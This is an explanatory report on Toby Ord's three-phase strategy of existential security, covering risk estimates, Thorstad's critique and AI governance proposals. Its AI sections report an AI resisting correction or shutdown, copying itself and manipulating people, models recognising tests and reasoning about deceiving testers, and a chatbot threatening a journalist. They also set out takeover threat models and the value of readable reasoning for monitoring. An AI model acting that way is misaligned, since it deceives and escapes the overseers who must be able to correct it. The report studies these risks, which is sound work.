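# Toby Ord's existential security and his three-phase strategy for humanity

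## Ord's three phases and what existential security means

Existential security is the philosopher Toby Ord's name for a state in which the risk of permanently ruining humanity's prospects is low and stays low. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) makes reaching it the first phase of a three-phase strategy for humanity. The second phase is the Long Reflection, a period in which people work out what kind of future is worth having. Humanity sets about achieving its potential, whatever that turns out to be, only in the third phase.

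Ord's strategy proposes an order in which humanity should do things over a timescale of centuries, without prescribing a particular vision of the good future. It is addressed to humanity as a whole, and no existing body could adopt it on everyone's behalf. Ord, an Oxford ethicist who had worked mainly on global poverty, came to existential risk late and, by his own account, reluctantly. He took it up because of how much is at stake. Humanity is about 200,000 years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more.

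### Why safety comes first

An existential catastrophe closes off every later choice, while postponing humanity's grander projects sacrifices very little. The expansion of the universe does give humanity a reason to hurry into space, because whole galaxies pass out of reach each year, but Ord replies in *The Precipice* that the relative loss each year is only "about one part in five billion".

At that rate, a delay of 10,000 years would forfeit about two millionths of the resources humanity could reach. Lowering the total risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would make up for a delay of about fifty million years. Ord puts the risk over the next century at one in six. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18 percent a year, so the expected loss from a year at that level of risk is roughly nine million times the loss from a year's delay. The comparison assumes that the value of the future grows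 in proportion to the resources it can use. Under that assumption, the ratio is so large that errors in the inputs hardly matter. Someone who cares chiefly about people now alive, and about what new technology could do for them, would weigh delay quite differently.

However, delay does little harm only if humanity is safe while it waits. If the risk were one in six per century, humanity would almost certainly suffer a catastrophe before it finished a reflection lasting a hundred centuries. Security therefore has to come before reflection. Reflection comes before the third phase because some steps towards a grand future would be irreversible, and the people taking them might be badly wrong about morality. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, cite Immanuel Kant as a warning, since he was an early champion of universal democracy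 but also held that women had no place in civil society.

In *How can we save the world?* (2021), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Ord says that spreading to other planets first to become safe, as many people have suggested, would not fundamentally solve the problem of existential risk. He grants that settlements would protect against disasters that strike one planet at a time, such as an asteroid impact. They would do much less against war, a deliberately spread pathogen or hostile AI, any of which could reach all the settlements. If settlement halved the risk from one in six per century to one in twelve, humanity could still expect to last only twelve centuries on average, instead of six.

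### What counts as an existential risk

Ord defines existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is the event in which such a risk comes true. It can take three forms:

- extinction, which leaves a world without humans;
- unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but civilisation never returns;
- unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can escape.

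The definition draws heavily on the work of earlier philosophers. In 1984 Derek Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of people, or between that war and one that kills everyone. Parfit chose the second, though most people would choose the first. He reasoned that killing the last one percent would also prevent all future generations from existing. In 2002 Nick Bostrom, later Ord's colleague at Oxford, extended the idea beyond extinction to other outcomes that would destroy humanity's future just as permanently.

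The definition requires permanence. A plague that killed most of humanity would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt, and Ord explicitly excludes new dark ages, terrible as they would be. This makes the category narrow, and some types of catastrophe within it have few convincing examples. In his interview with Clearer Thinking, Ord sympathises with people who doubt that any collapse would be both deep enough to prevent recovery and likely enough to worry about.

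Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure*, describes how a dystopia might become lasting. He imagines a totalitarian regime that at first needs to survive only twenty years, which might be long enough to put surveillance into every room. With AI to watch the recordings, the regime might then last another hundred years, during which it could develop still better means of control. Ord does not know whether this is possible. This third form is also hard to define, because calling a lasting social order a dystopia requires a judgement about what makes a future worth having, which the Long Reflection is meant to work out. Extreme cases such as perpetual tyranny would count as dystopias whatever the answer, but less extreme cases may depend on it.

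### The Precipice and the size of the danger

Ord calls the present period the Precipice and dates it from 1945, when nuclear weapons first made it plausible that humanity could destroy itself. He adopts the astronomer Carl Sagan's diagnosis, from the 1994 book *Pale Blue Dot*, that humanity has become powerful without becoming wise to match. He illustrates it with an incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine, out of radio contact and under American depth charges, ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. Their agreement would have been enough to fire it on any of the three other submarines in the group, but this one happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

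Natural hazards give a baseline for judging the new ones. Humanity has survived some 2,000 centuries of asteroids and supervolcanoes. If these had carried a one percent chance of extinction per century, the odds of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. Ord's best guess for all natural risks together is one in 10,000 per century. He puts the total risk in the twentieth century at around one percent, and the risk this century at one in six. Risk this high cannot last long, because either humanity reduces it within a few centuries or a catastrophe ends the period.

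The table gives the main estimates for the hundred years after the book appeared. It also gives Ord's judgment of how each had changed, from *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk published in February 2024. "Unaligned AI" means AI that does not reliably pursue what its designers or humanity intend.

| Source of risk | Estimate in 2020 | Direction by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | mixed |
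| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |
| All existential risks | 1 in 6 | no clear direction |

These estimates are Ord's best guesses, usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten. Nobody can check them against a track record, as they could a weather forecaster's, because an existential catastrophe happens at most once. Ord gives numbers anyway because he thinks vague language hides disagreement. "I'd love to be pinned down", he writes in *The Precipice*. That is a fair reason to give a figure, but it doesn't make the figure accurate. The estimates mostly convey a ranking of the risks. Ord puts the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, and without AI the total would fall by more than half.

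President Kennedy put the chance that the 1962 crisis would end in full-scale nuclear war at between a third and a half. Ord's figure for nuclear war is low because it is the chance that nuclear war will cause an existential catastrophe. He knew of no established scientific pathway by which a war fought with existing arsenals would cause extinction, and no solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation.

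The scope of the AI estimate is less clear. Ord concentrates on systems that seize control, but also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future run by AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* says it is unclear whether the 1 in 10 includes the last two. In an interview for *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord distinguished four dangers: takeover by AI, seizure of power by people using AI, AI-assisted weapons such as engineered viruses, and a gradual loss of human control. He did not know which was the greatest.

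In 2024 Ord judged that climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered, and partly because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Humanity brought about the first change, but the second only showed that the risk had been lower all along. He judged that nuclear risk had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last US–Russian arms control treaty and the withdrawal of a foundation that had supplied about 45 percent of the money for work on nuclear peace. Larger arsenals would also weaken the reasoning behind his original estimate of 1 in 1,000. On pandemics, he weighed the arrival of several Covid vaccines within a year against feeble spending on defence against the next outbreak.

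For AI, Ord counted a race between the world's largest companies among the bad developments and a sudden interest from governments among the good. He also took some comfort that the language models of the time were not inherently agents, meaning systems that act in the world to achieve a goal. That comfort had gone by November 2025, when he described in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* models that further training had made more like agents again. Some of them recognised tests and reasoned about how to deceive the testers. He had called the case for AI risk the most speculative in the book, but described it as "less speculative now".

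Ord has since estimated when transformative AI will arrive, by which he means systems capable of taking over the world and of at least doubling the pace of scientific progress. According to Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, his median date is 2038, with an 80 percent interval running from about three years to more than a hundred. One in six is still the overall estimate to use, but if the median is about right, much of the AI share of that risk could come early in the century.

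### Preserving and protecting

The term existential security predates the book. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, released in January 2018, the philosopher William MacAskill described a first stage that brings extinction risks down "basically to zero" and puts humanity in a position of existential security. A long reflection of perhaps 10,000 years would follow, before any attempt to settle the stars or build civilisation in one particular way. Priority is hard to assign. Ord and MacAskill were writing a book on moral uncertainty together, and when MacAskill interviewed him for *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), Ord had been at work on *The Precipice* for a couple of years. The detailed account, at any rate, is Ord's. (Nathan Sears, also in 2020, used the same term for something else, a framework for security policy centred on human survival.)

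Ord divides the work of reaching existential security into two strands, preserving humanity's potential and protecting it. Preserving means getting through the dangers of the next few decades. It includes direct work on the most pressing risks and on what Ord calls risk factors, conditions that raise existential risk but are not themselves existential catastrophes. His main example is war between great powers. He guesses that certainty of avoiding such a war for a century would remove about a tenth of the total existential risk, more than eliminating asteroids or most other single hazards would. Preserving also includes technical projects. For example, Ord favours a test that sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample, so that a hospital could identify an unknown virus within a day.

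Protecting means building safeguards that last. Ord envisions a process that unfolds over decades, starting with people taking existential risk seriously as a moral matter and moving through international norms to treaties and governance. Protecting also includes building general resilience to disaster. It doesn't require foreseeing every future risk, as long as institutions and habits are in place to avoid new risks or manage them as soon as they appear.

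Ord compares preserving to fighting the latest fire, and protecting to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat. He wants both to proceed in parallel, but judged in 2024 that humanity was still "mainly in the putting-out-fires stage". Covid suggests that preserving does not naturally lead to protecting. Ord had expected a clear and present danger to unite people, and it did for a few months, but then the response split along familiar political lines. Biosecurity specialists had planned for a burst of spending that would later fade, but even the burst did not come.

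The best way to divide effort between the strands may vary with the period. If the risk was about one percent in the twentieth century and is one in six now, some people in the early Cold War might have done the most good by building a community able to deal with the greater dangers ahead. Ord finds this plausible, but adds that it is difficult to make communities that survive into the next century. He is more confident that the total effort is too small. He told Clearer Thinking that, by any reasonable accounting, humanity spends more each year on ice cream than on reducing existential risk. He would first raise spending on existential risk to match spending on ice cream, and then perhaps to one or a few percent of world output. He does not know what spending beyond that would buy.

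Ord sometimes reduces the two strands to a slogan, "avoid failing immediately, and make it impossible to fail". The second half overstates his view. Elsewhere he writes "almost impossible", and he says that zero risk is an impossible target and that pursuing it could well be counterproductive. MacAskill's "basically zero" is more demanding, at least in its wording. Existential security requires the total risk over the whole future to be small, so there can be some risk in every century as long as it keeps falling or is already minute. Ord likens this to a budget, because humanity can take only so much existential risk over its entire existence, and whatever one generation uses up is unavailable to later ones.

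## How far risk must fall, and whether it is likely to

Existential security depends on the total risk over humanity's whole future, and small risks add up. The chance of surviving many centuries is the product of the chances of surviving each one. If the risk stayed at 1 percent per century, Ord calculates, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only 5 percent as long as it has already survived. Its chance of lasting 500 centuries would be less than 1 percent.

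Humanity's long-term chances are much better if the risk shrinks quickly enough. In Ord's example, the risk is 1 percent in the first century and falls by a tenth each century after that, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent, and so on. The risks add up to no more than 10 percent over any number of centuries. Humanity then has about a 90.46 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, where "never" means until it meets some external limit, such as the death of the last stars.

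Ord's "risk budget" for the whole future would therefore have to be strict. If it were 10 percent, a century at 1 percent risk would use up a tenth of it, and a century at Ord's present estimate of one in six would exceed it.

The risk need not keep falling for ever. A constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year adds up to about 1 percent over a trillion years. A risk that does keep falling may not be enough if it falls too slowly. If it were 1 percent in the first century, half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third and so on, the total would grow without limit and catastrophe would eventually be certain. Humanity would still have about an 87 percent chance of lasting a million centuries.

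Ord wants humanity to bring the risk down to a very low level this century, and only then rely on gradual reductions. The table shows how much depends on that initial drop by giving the chance of never suffering a catastrophe for two starting levels of risk and two rates of decline. The 90 percent figure is Ord's, and the other three were calculated for this report by the same method.

| Risk in the first century | Risk falls by a tenth each century | Risk halves each century |
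|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 98% |
| 1 in 6 | 17% | 70% |

The chance of survival depends on both the starting level of risk and how fast it declines. If the risk were one in six in the first century and zero afterwards, the chance of survival would still be only 83 percent.

Ord gives two reasons why constant effort could be enough to keep reducing risk. First, some work lowers the risk in many centuries at once, such as research on existential risk, habits of prudence and patience, and institutions that manage dangers. Second, there may be a limited number of technological dangers to invent, so that humanity eventually stops creating new ones. This would help mainly by giving lasting safeguards a chance to catch up, because the old dangers would remain. People would still know how to engineer a pandemic, for example, and the risk from that knowledge would fall only if defences kept improving.

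### Thorstad's challenge

Ord treats the high present risk as a reason to put safety first. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that high risk can instead weaken the case for doing so. He developed the argument further, while at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, in *High risk, low reward*, a paper for *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. He disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value.

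He starts from a model that Ord himself helped to devise. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four times as much as a single century if the risk is 20 percent, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1 percent.

In the model, cutting the risk in this century alone by a fraction f is worth fv, whatever the initial risk. The cut raises the chance of surviving the century by fr, and surviving it is worth v/r, so r cancels out. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut removes more of it, but the expected future is shorter. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1, which is a great deal by ordinary standards but not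 astronomical.

Lasting safeguards help less than one might expect. Under Thorstad's formula, an action that cut the risk by 90 percent in every future century, from 20 percent to 2 percent, would be worth forty-five centuries like the present one. The remaining risk would still be constant and far from minute, so humanity would also fail Ord's test. Assuming that life keeps improving doesn't help much either while risk is high. If the value of a century grew with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, a 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk would be worth 4.5 centuries like the present one. The same percentage cut in a 0.2 percent risk would be worth almost 50,000.

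The best escape, in Thorstad's view, is the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Let N be the number of perilous centuries, including this one, and let S be the value of the future that follows them. If the later risk is q per century, S is v(1 − q)/q. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth:

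fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The first term never exceeds the value of one century, so any astronomical value must come from the second term, which multiplies the added chance of reaching safety by the value of safety. The next table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of value, for a 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
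|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 |

(In the prose of both papers, Thorstad pairs the 160 with a later risk of 0.1 percent. His formula and his tables give 16 for that case.)

The perilous period therefore has to be short, and the risk after it very low. *High risk, low reward* compares this to the situation of a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger will last only for the weekend. But if it will last all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

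Thorstad's table may understate the value of reducing risk on Ord's view, because it holds later risk constant, whereas Ord wants it to keep falling. Suppose that humanity, after surviving two perilous centuries, had a 90 percent chance of lasting another million centuries. The same 10 percent cut would then be worth at least 14,000 centuries, and someone who gave that prospect only one chance in a hundred would still value the cut at more than 140 centuries (this report's calculation). *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a similar objection, arguing that to avoid enormous values, one must think it almost impossible that humanity will ever bring the risk close to zero. The objection is strong, but even a probability of one in a hundred needs to be supported by an account of how the risk could fall from 20 percent to a small fraction of 1 percent within a few centuries.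 Thorstad examines three such accounts.

### Wisdom

Ord writes that humanity lacks "the maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. He compares humanity to a young person who may yet grow up by acquiring virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. These would be virtues of civilisation as a whole, so they could grow even if the average person became no more patient or prudent.

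Thorstad objects that neither Ord nor Carl Sagan, who inspired this line of thought, explains why virtues such as unity and patience would grow or how they would reduce the risk by so much. If the government of a country with 5 percent of the world's people came to act for everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. The government of China or India would have fewer than seven times as many. Thorstad infers that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to such governments, far short of the change required. He also expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are.

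The argument about unity doesn't quite work. It measures how much more a united humanity would care about its survival, but rivalry can create danger between parties who already care a great deal. Two states might each build a terrible weapon because they fear the other will build it first. If that fear went away, both might stop, even if they valued survival no more than before. Unity could therefore reduce the risk by much more than a factor of twenty. Thorstad is more convincing when he asks for a mechanism. Ord describes the character that a safe civilisation would have, but that description isn't yet a reason to expect humanity to acquire it.

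### Economic growth

Aschenbrenner (2020) proposed a mechanism by which risk could fall. *Existential risk and growth* models a society that divides its workers and researchers between consumption and safety. As people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they shift resources into safety. In the model, risk rises and then falls, forming an inverted U that economists call a Kuznets curve. Some economists had already proposed a similar curve for pollution. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), models in which societies give growing priority to safety seem consistent with the data.

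*High risk, low reward* ranks this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but raises several doubts:

- The model makes consumption the source of risk, while people who think the risk is high mostly blame technology, such as AI and the tools for engineering pathogens.
- Safety research can itself be dangerous. A technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send them towards it.
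- The result assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the expense to others.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the model in *Existential Risk and Growth*, and say in a footnote that the new version withstands Thorstad's criticism. Technology, A, now raises the risk directly. Society chooses what share, x, of its potential consumption to enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety. The risk at any moment is proportional to A^α × x^β, where α measures how strongly technology raises the risk and β how strongly giving up consumption reduces it.

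Even if every technological advance is dangerous in itself, the risk can fall in the long run under two conditions. The first is that β exceeds α, so that a society could make itself safer by holding consumption steady and devoting all further gains to safety. The second concerns γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. If γ is greater than 1, the willingness to pay for safety rises fast enough to keep the total risk finite. If γ is exactly 1, the risk declines roughly like the sequence 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4%, and catastrophe is still certain eventually. If γ is less than 1, the risk eventually settles at a constant level.

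In a simulation with γ at 1.5, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find about a 65 percent chance of survival from the present onward. Their parameters imply that the risk eventually falls by about a third each century (the author's own calculation), compared with a tenth in Ord's example. They set the present risk at 0.1 percent a year, or just under 10 percent a century, which is well below Ord's estimate. They also chose some parameters so that the risk would begin to fall about twenty-five years from now, which makes the curve easy to see. The 65 percent figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

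The new model answers Thorstad's objection about consumption. It deals with dangerous safety research only by assumption, since setting β greater than α assumes that sacrifice can outpace danger. If that is false, the model allows no escape unless consumption falls to zero. The objection about spending mostly stands. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the planner who sets policy need not care much about the distant future, which is a real gain because a moderately selfish society might then make itself safe. However, their planner has no rivals. In the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft points out that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". Trammell and Aschenbrenner also accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could overturn their result.

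Their work also bears on whether humanity should halt technological development while it reflects. If existing technology is dangerous, halting all development freezes the risk at its present level, and a constant risk eventually ends in catastrophe. A later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is compatible with restricting particular technologies, which the 2024 version expressly allows. The conclusion is less secure where the danger lies in developing a technology rather than in having it. Bringing a hazardous experiment forward by ten years does not make it safer, and running several at once could be worse than running them in turn. Both the model and Ord rule out a long and peaceful reflection at today's level of risk.

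### Space settlement

Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation must become spacefaring to stay alive. If ten settlements each faced an independent one-in-six risk of destruction every century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in sixty million (author's calculation). But Ord objects that a war or a hostile AI could reach all the settlements, in which case the risks would not be independent.

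Space settlement would protect best against natural hazards, but, as *High risk, low reward* points out, these make up so little of Ord's total risk that removing them would hardly change it. Some writers expect settlement to increase the danger by leading to military conflict. The astronomer Milan Ćirković makes a better argument for settlement in the long run. If nothing can travel faster than light, settlements scattered over many light years might have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading from elsewhere.

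Thorstad replies that such a civilisation is many millennia away. In his model, even if the perilous period lasts only twenty centuries, a 10 percent cut in today's risk is worth no more than three centuries. Though critical of Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) shares his underlying worry and suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer". Space settlement might eventually be one, but it looks much better suited to keeping risk low in the distant future than to reducing it in the next few centuries.

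### A forecast and a goal

Thorstad thinks the risk is unlikely to fall soon to a very low level and stay there. He also argues that, unless it does, cutting the risk today has only modest value. The mathematics supports only the second claim. He bases the first on his view that the opposing arguments are inconclusive. He has also become more cautious. In the 2022 working paper, he called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", whereas *High risk, low reward* describes it as "not well supported". He made clear in an August 2022 forum post that his doubts cover only arguments that do not appeal to AI.

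Ord makes no such prediction in either direction. In a passage of *The Precipice* reproduced in *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, he writes that over the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its potential for ever. Existential security is a goal, and people can reasonably pursue a goal even when they will probably fail, so evidence that failure is likely doesn't show that they should aim at something else.

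The conditional claim affects Ord's case for putting safety first. He compares the loss from delay with the gain from cutting *total* risk by one percentage point, but cutting this century's risk by a point cuts the total by nearly a point only if later centuries are nearly safe. Otherwise, most of the gain disappears. Cutting this century's risk may still be worthwhile for people now alive, as Thorstad allows, but it would then compete with work on poverty and disease on much more equal terms.

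In Thorstad's model, protecting is worth far more than preserving. If risk is 20 percent in each of two perilous centuries and 1 percent in every century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 1.6 centuries of value, while lowering the later risk to 0.1 percent adds about 576 (the author's own calculation). The two tasks may differ just as much in difficulty, and Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could last, or leave successors, for millions of years. But each generation that inherited a low risk could repair or replace the safeguards, so the institutions would not have to last unaided.

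## What existential security requires of advanced AI

Thorstad's doubts about a rapid fall in risk leave aside advanced AI as a possible cause. Some people expect it to end the time of perils by bringing every other danger under control, but it is also the largest single danger in Ord's estimates. A strategy for existential security therefore needs a policy on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Humanity could build superintelligence and rely on it for protection, use weaker systems to protect itself, or forbid superintelligence until people know how to make it safe and agree that they want it. Ord now favours the third option.

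### How Ord's picture of the danger changed

In *The Precipice*, Ord feared an AI agent that would seek power. He had in mind reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. If its designers specified the reward badly, a capable enough system would have reason to stop them from correcting it or switching it off. Money, computing power and influence would help it whatever its goal. It wouldn't need a body, since it could copy itself across the internet and pay or persuade people to act for it. The best systems of the day, such as the Go program AlphaGo, had learned to outmanoeuvre any human opponent but, as Ord recalled in his 2024 talk, had learned nothing about human values.

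Language models had changed part of this by 2024. They had been trained on roughly a trillion words, many of them about people judging one another's conduct, so machines could now be taught about ethics, and the remaining difficulty was to make them care. Ord also thought that models trained on human writing might rise quickly to the human level and then slow down. However, training had become so expensive that once-cautious laboratories now depended on giant companies that wanted products quickly. A chatbot that Microsoft released in 2023 threatened revenge on a journalist. But governments were paying attention, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risk at a British summit later that year.

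By July 2026, when he recorded the interview 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord was most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. He thinks it unlikely to cause an intelligence explosion, a runaway growth in AI's abilities, but he finds the possibility credible. He also thinks the process has become somewhat safer than the one he worried about fifteen years ago, when people imagined a single program rewriting itself overnight. Thousands of researchers now work alongside the systems and can correct mistakes. Even so, he sees four dangers in a speed-up:

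- Research on making AI more capable would probably accelerate more than research on controlling it, so humanity would reach each level of capability less prepared.
- A misaligned system could pass on its own aims to the next one, and so to all later ones.
- Society would have less chance to learn from the failures of intermediate systems, as it learned from slow cars before fast ones.
- The leading company could pull far ahead. If it made five years of progress in one, a rival that had been a year behind would be five years behind by the old measure.

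### Superintelligence as the way out

Bostrom calls a world order a "singleton" if it has a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he argued that a superintelligence might establish a singleton and could then reduce most other human-made dangers. He therefore wanted superintelligence to arrive before certain other dangerous technologies. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens threaten humanity for as long as it remains vulnerable to them, whereas the danger from superintelligence lies mostly in the transition to it. If humanity has to make that transition some day, waiting means running the other risks for longer.

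This is the most direct answer to Thorstad's demand for a mechanism, but it's a weak argument for haste. Without unaligned AI, Ord's one-in-six risk estimate falls to about 7 percent a century, or a little under 0.8 percent a decade (author's calculation, treating the risks as independent). Even if an aligned superintelligence would eliminate all of that remaining risk on the day it arrived, a ten-year delay would still reduce the overall risk if it lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.

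Thorstad doubts that AI will become so powerful so quickly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find as research advances, that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential step, and that huge increases in computing have often produced only modest improvements in performance. Ord made a similar observation about language models in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that halving a certain kind of error had taken a million times as much computing and that halving it again would take another million times as much. If Thorstad is right, AI will not soon protect humanity from its other dangers, but a sudden takeover by AI is also less likely. Humanity could still lose control gradually, since that would not require AI to improve so rapidly.

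Trying to build advanced AI first could itself cause a war. Ord has in mind *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the economists behind the growth model, urged the United States to keep its lead in AI. As Ord reads it, America would use the lead to disarm China. But a state that expected its nuclear arsenal to become worthless soon would have a strong incentive to threaten nuclear retaliation before that happened, just as Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield gave the Soviet Union a reason to strike before the shield was ready. Ord had heard of five Chinese translations of the essay, and he compares the plan to leaving one's queen open to capture and hoping the opponent won't notice.

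An agency powerful enough to defeat every threat to its supremacy can also defeat every attempt to correct it. If its makers had given it mistaken values, or values that served only themselves, humanity might be safe from extinction but locked into a dystopia.

### Weaker AI as protection

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a more modest plan in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published in 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. They recommend speeding up three kinds of AI application: those that help people foresee and understand dangers, those that help rivals negotiate and keep agreements, and those that tackle particular risks, for example by automating alignment research. They think even a small acceleration could matter if it meant a protective tool arrived before the danger it guards against. This work can begin without a treaty, and much of it would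 be useful anyway.

Ord had suggested something similar in 2024. Laboratories might first build an aligned system that was not an agent and use it to make agents safe, or governments might ban advanced agents and let people keep the benefits of other AI systems. Either approach would be harder now that companies routinely train their models to act as agents.

The AI abilities that help protect against risks can also create them. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, raised the number of known structures from about 50,000 to 200 million. Ord thinks that faster progress in biology may also create new risks faster than people can respond, and that language models could help more people learn to engineer a pathogen. Alignment research has a further difficulty. According to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (80000_Hours, 2026), all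 the major companies intend to use AI to make AI safe, so they will be relying on systems whose reliability is in doubt. And if Ord is right that AI speeds up capabilities more than safety, better tools alone will not let safety catch up. They would do more good if something slowed frontier AI development in the meantime.

### The case for a moratorium

Ord signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. He now prefers a moratorium, which would stay in force until society decides there is a compelling case to lift it. A pause ends by default, and the word suggests that everyone wants to reach the destination, only a little later. Ord compares a moratorium to a family's rule against skydiving. The parents may change their minds if a child later produces good evidence that skydiving is safe, but not merely because six months have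 passed.

Ord thinks superintelligence has to meet two conditions, safety and legitimacy. On safety, he would apply the ordinary standards of evidence for anyone who imposes a large risk on strangers. Even a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to some 80 million expected deaths, more than the Second World War caused, and the effort to prevent it falls far short of that scale. The heads of several leading AI companies, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, once signed principles that call for effort in proportion to the danger. Ord also signed them, and he thinks the companies are plainly not meeting them.

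Ord wants the discussion about superintelligence to spread beyond Silicon Valley and the West. Superintelligence might place every future generation under its "yoke", and he thinks it would be wrong to create it unless at least half the people on Earth considered it a good idea. He doesn't say how anyone would find out whether they did. Half is also a low threshold for an irreversible step, since future generations, who would be bound by it longest, have no vote.

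Ord admits that he doesn't know where to draw the line. One option is to cap AI capability, and another is to limit how much it may increase each year, though such a limit could still allow rapid progress. For example, Rodriguez and Cox introduce "Plan A", a proposed slowdown under which only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Companies could also cap how much AI output they use to automate their own research. Any such number would be arbitrary, but inspectors could check it. A ban on all recursive self-improvement would be harder to apply, because AI already writes code for its successors. Ord suggests that a panel of five judges could settle disputed cases by majority vote.

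He has generally favoured limits on computing power because they are easy to write into law and to inspect. But a fixed limit becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, the same limit would allow thirty-two times as much effective work after five years, so legislators would have to keep lowering it.

### Verification and norms

Ord thinks the key step would be an agreement between the United States and China, because each could then police its own sphere of influence. The main obstacle is verification. Future chips might report their location and shut down if someone blocked the signal, and inspectors might visit data centres. Ord thinks most people who call verification impossible have spent less than a day on the problem. When the superpowers wanted to reduce their fleets of nuclear bombers during the Cold War, someone eventually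 proposed sawing the planes in half and pulling the halves apart on the runway, where the other side could see them from the air.

Ord's equivalent for AI is a matched reduction. Each country would bring a million advanced chips to Geneva, test the other's, and then destroy them all or hand them to an international body for humanitarian work under joint supervision. The great merit of the idea is that neither country would need to know how many chips the other had hidden. However, equal cuts favour the country with more chips. If one had ten million and the other three million, the ratio between them would grow from 3.3 to one to 4.5 to one. Proportional cuts would avoid this, but they would require knowing each country's total, which the exchange was meant to make unnecessary. Neither country would learn how many chips the other had left, so a matched reduction could build trust or gain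 time but could not by itself enforce a ceiling.

Ord also puts unusual weight on morality. Around 1900, intellectuals widely assumed that people would breed or engineer superior humans once they knew how. The knowledge came, but almost nobody used it. Researchers no longer wanted to, so restraint didn't depend on inspectors watching every laboratory. For AI, he would start with a narrow norm against systems whose reasoning humans cannot read. Today's models mostly reason in ordinary language before they answer, which lets people monitor them. Ord says that a method that gained a substantial advantage by making this reasoning unreadable could be the worst piece of research anyone has ever done. AI companies already seem reluctant to pursue such methods, and a norm gets stronger the longer people observe it, as the taboo on using nuclear weapons did after the Korean War.

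The comparison with human genetics is only partly encouraging. Superintelligence could bring far more money and military power than cloning could. The genetic norm has also failed at least once, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. Medicine recovered from that violation, but a single violation involving superintelligence might be enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Norms could make violations rare and easier to report, but verification would still be needed to detect those that went unreported.

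### Objections that Ord accepts

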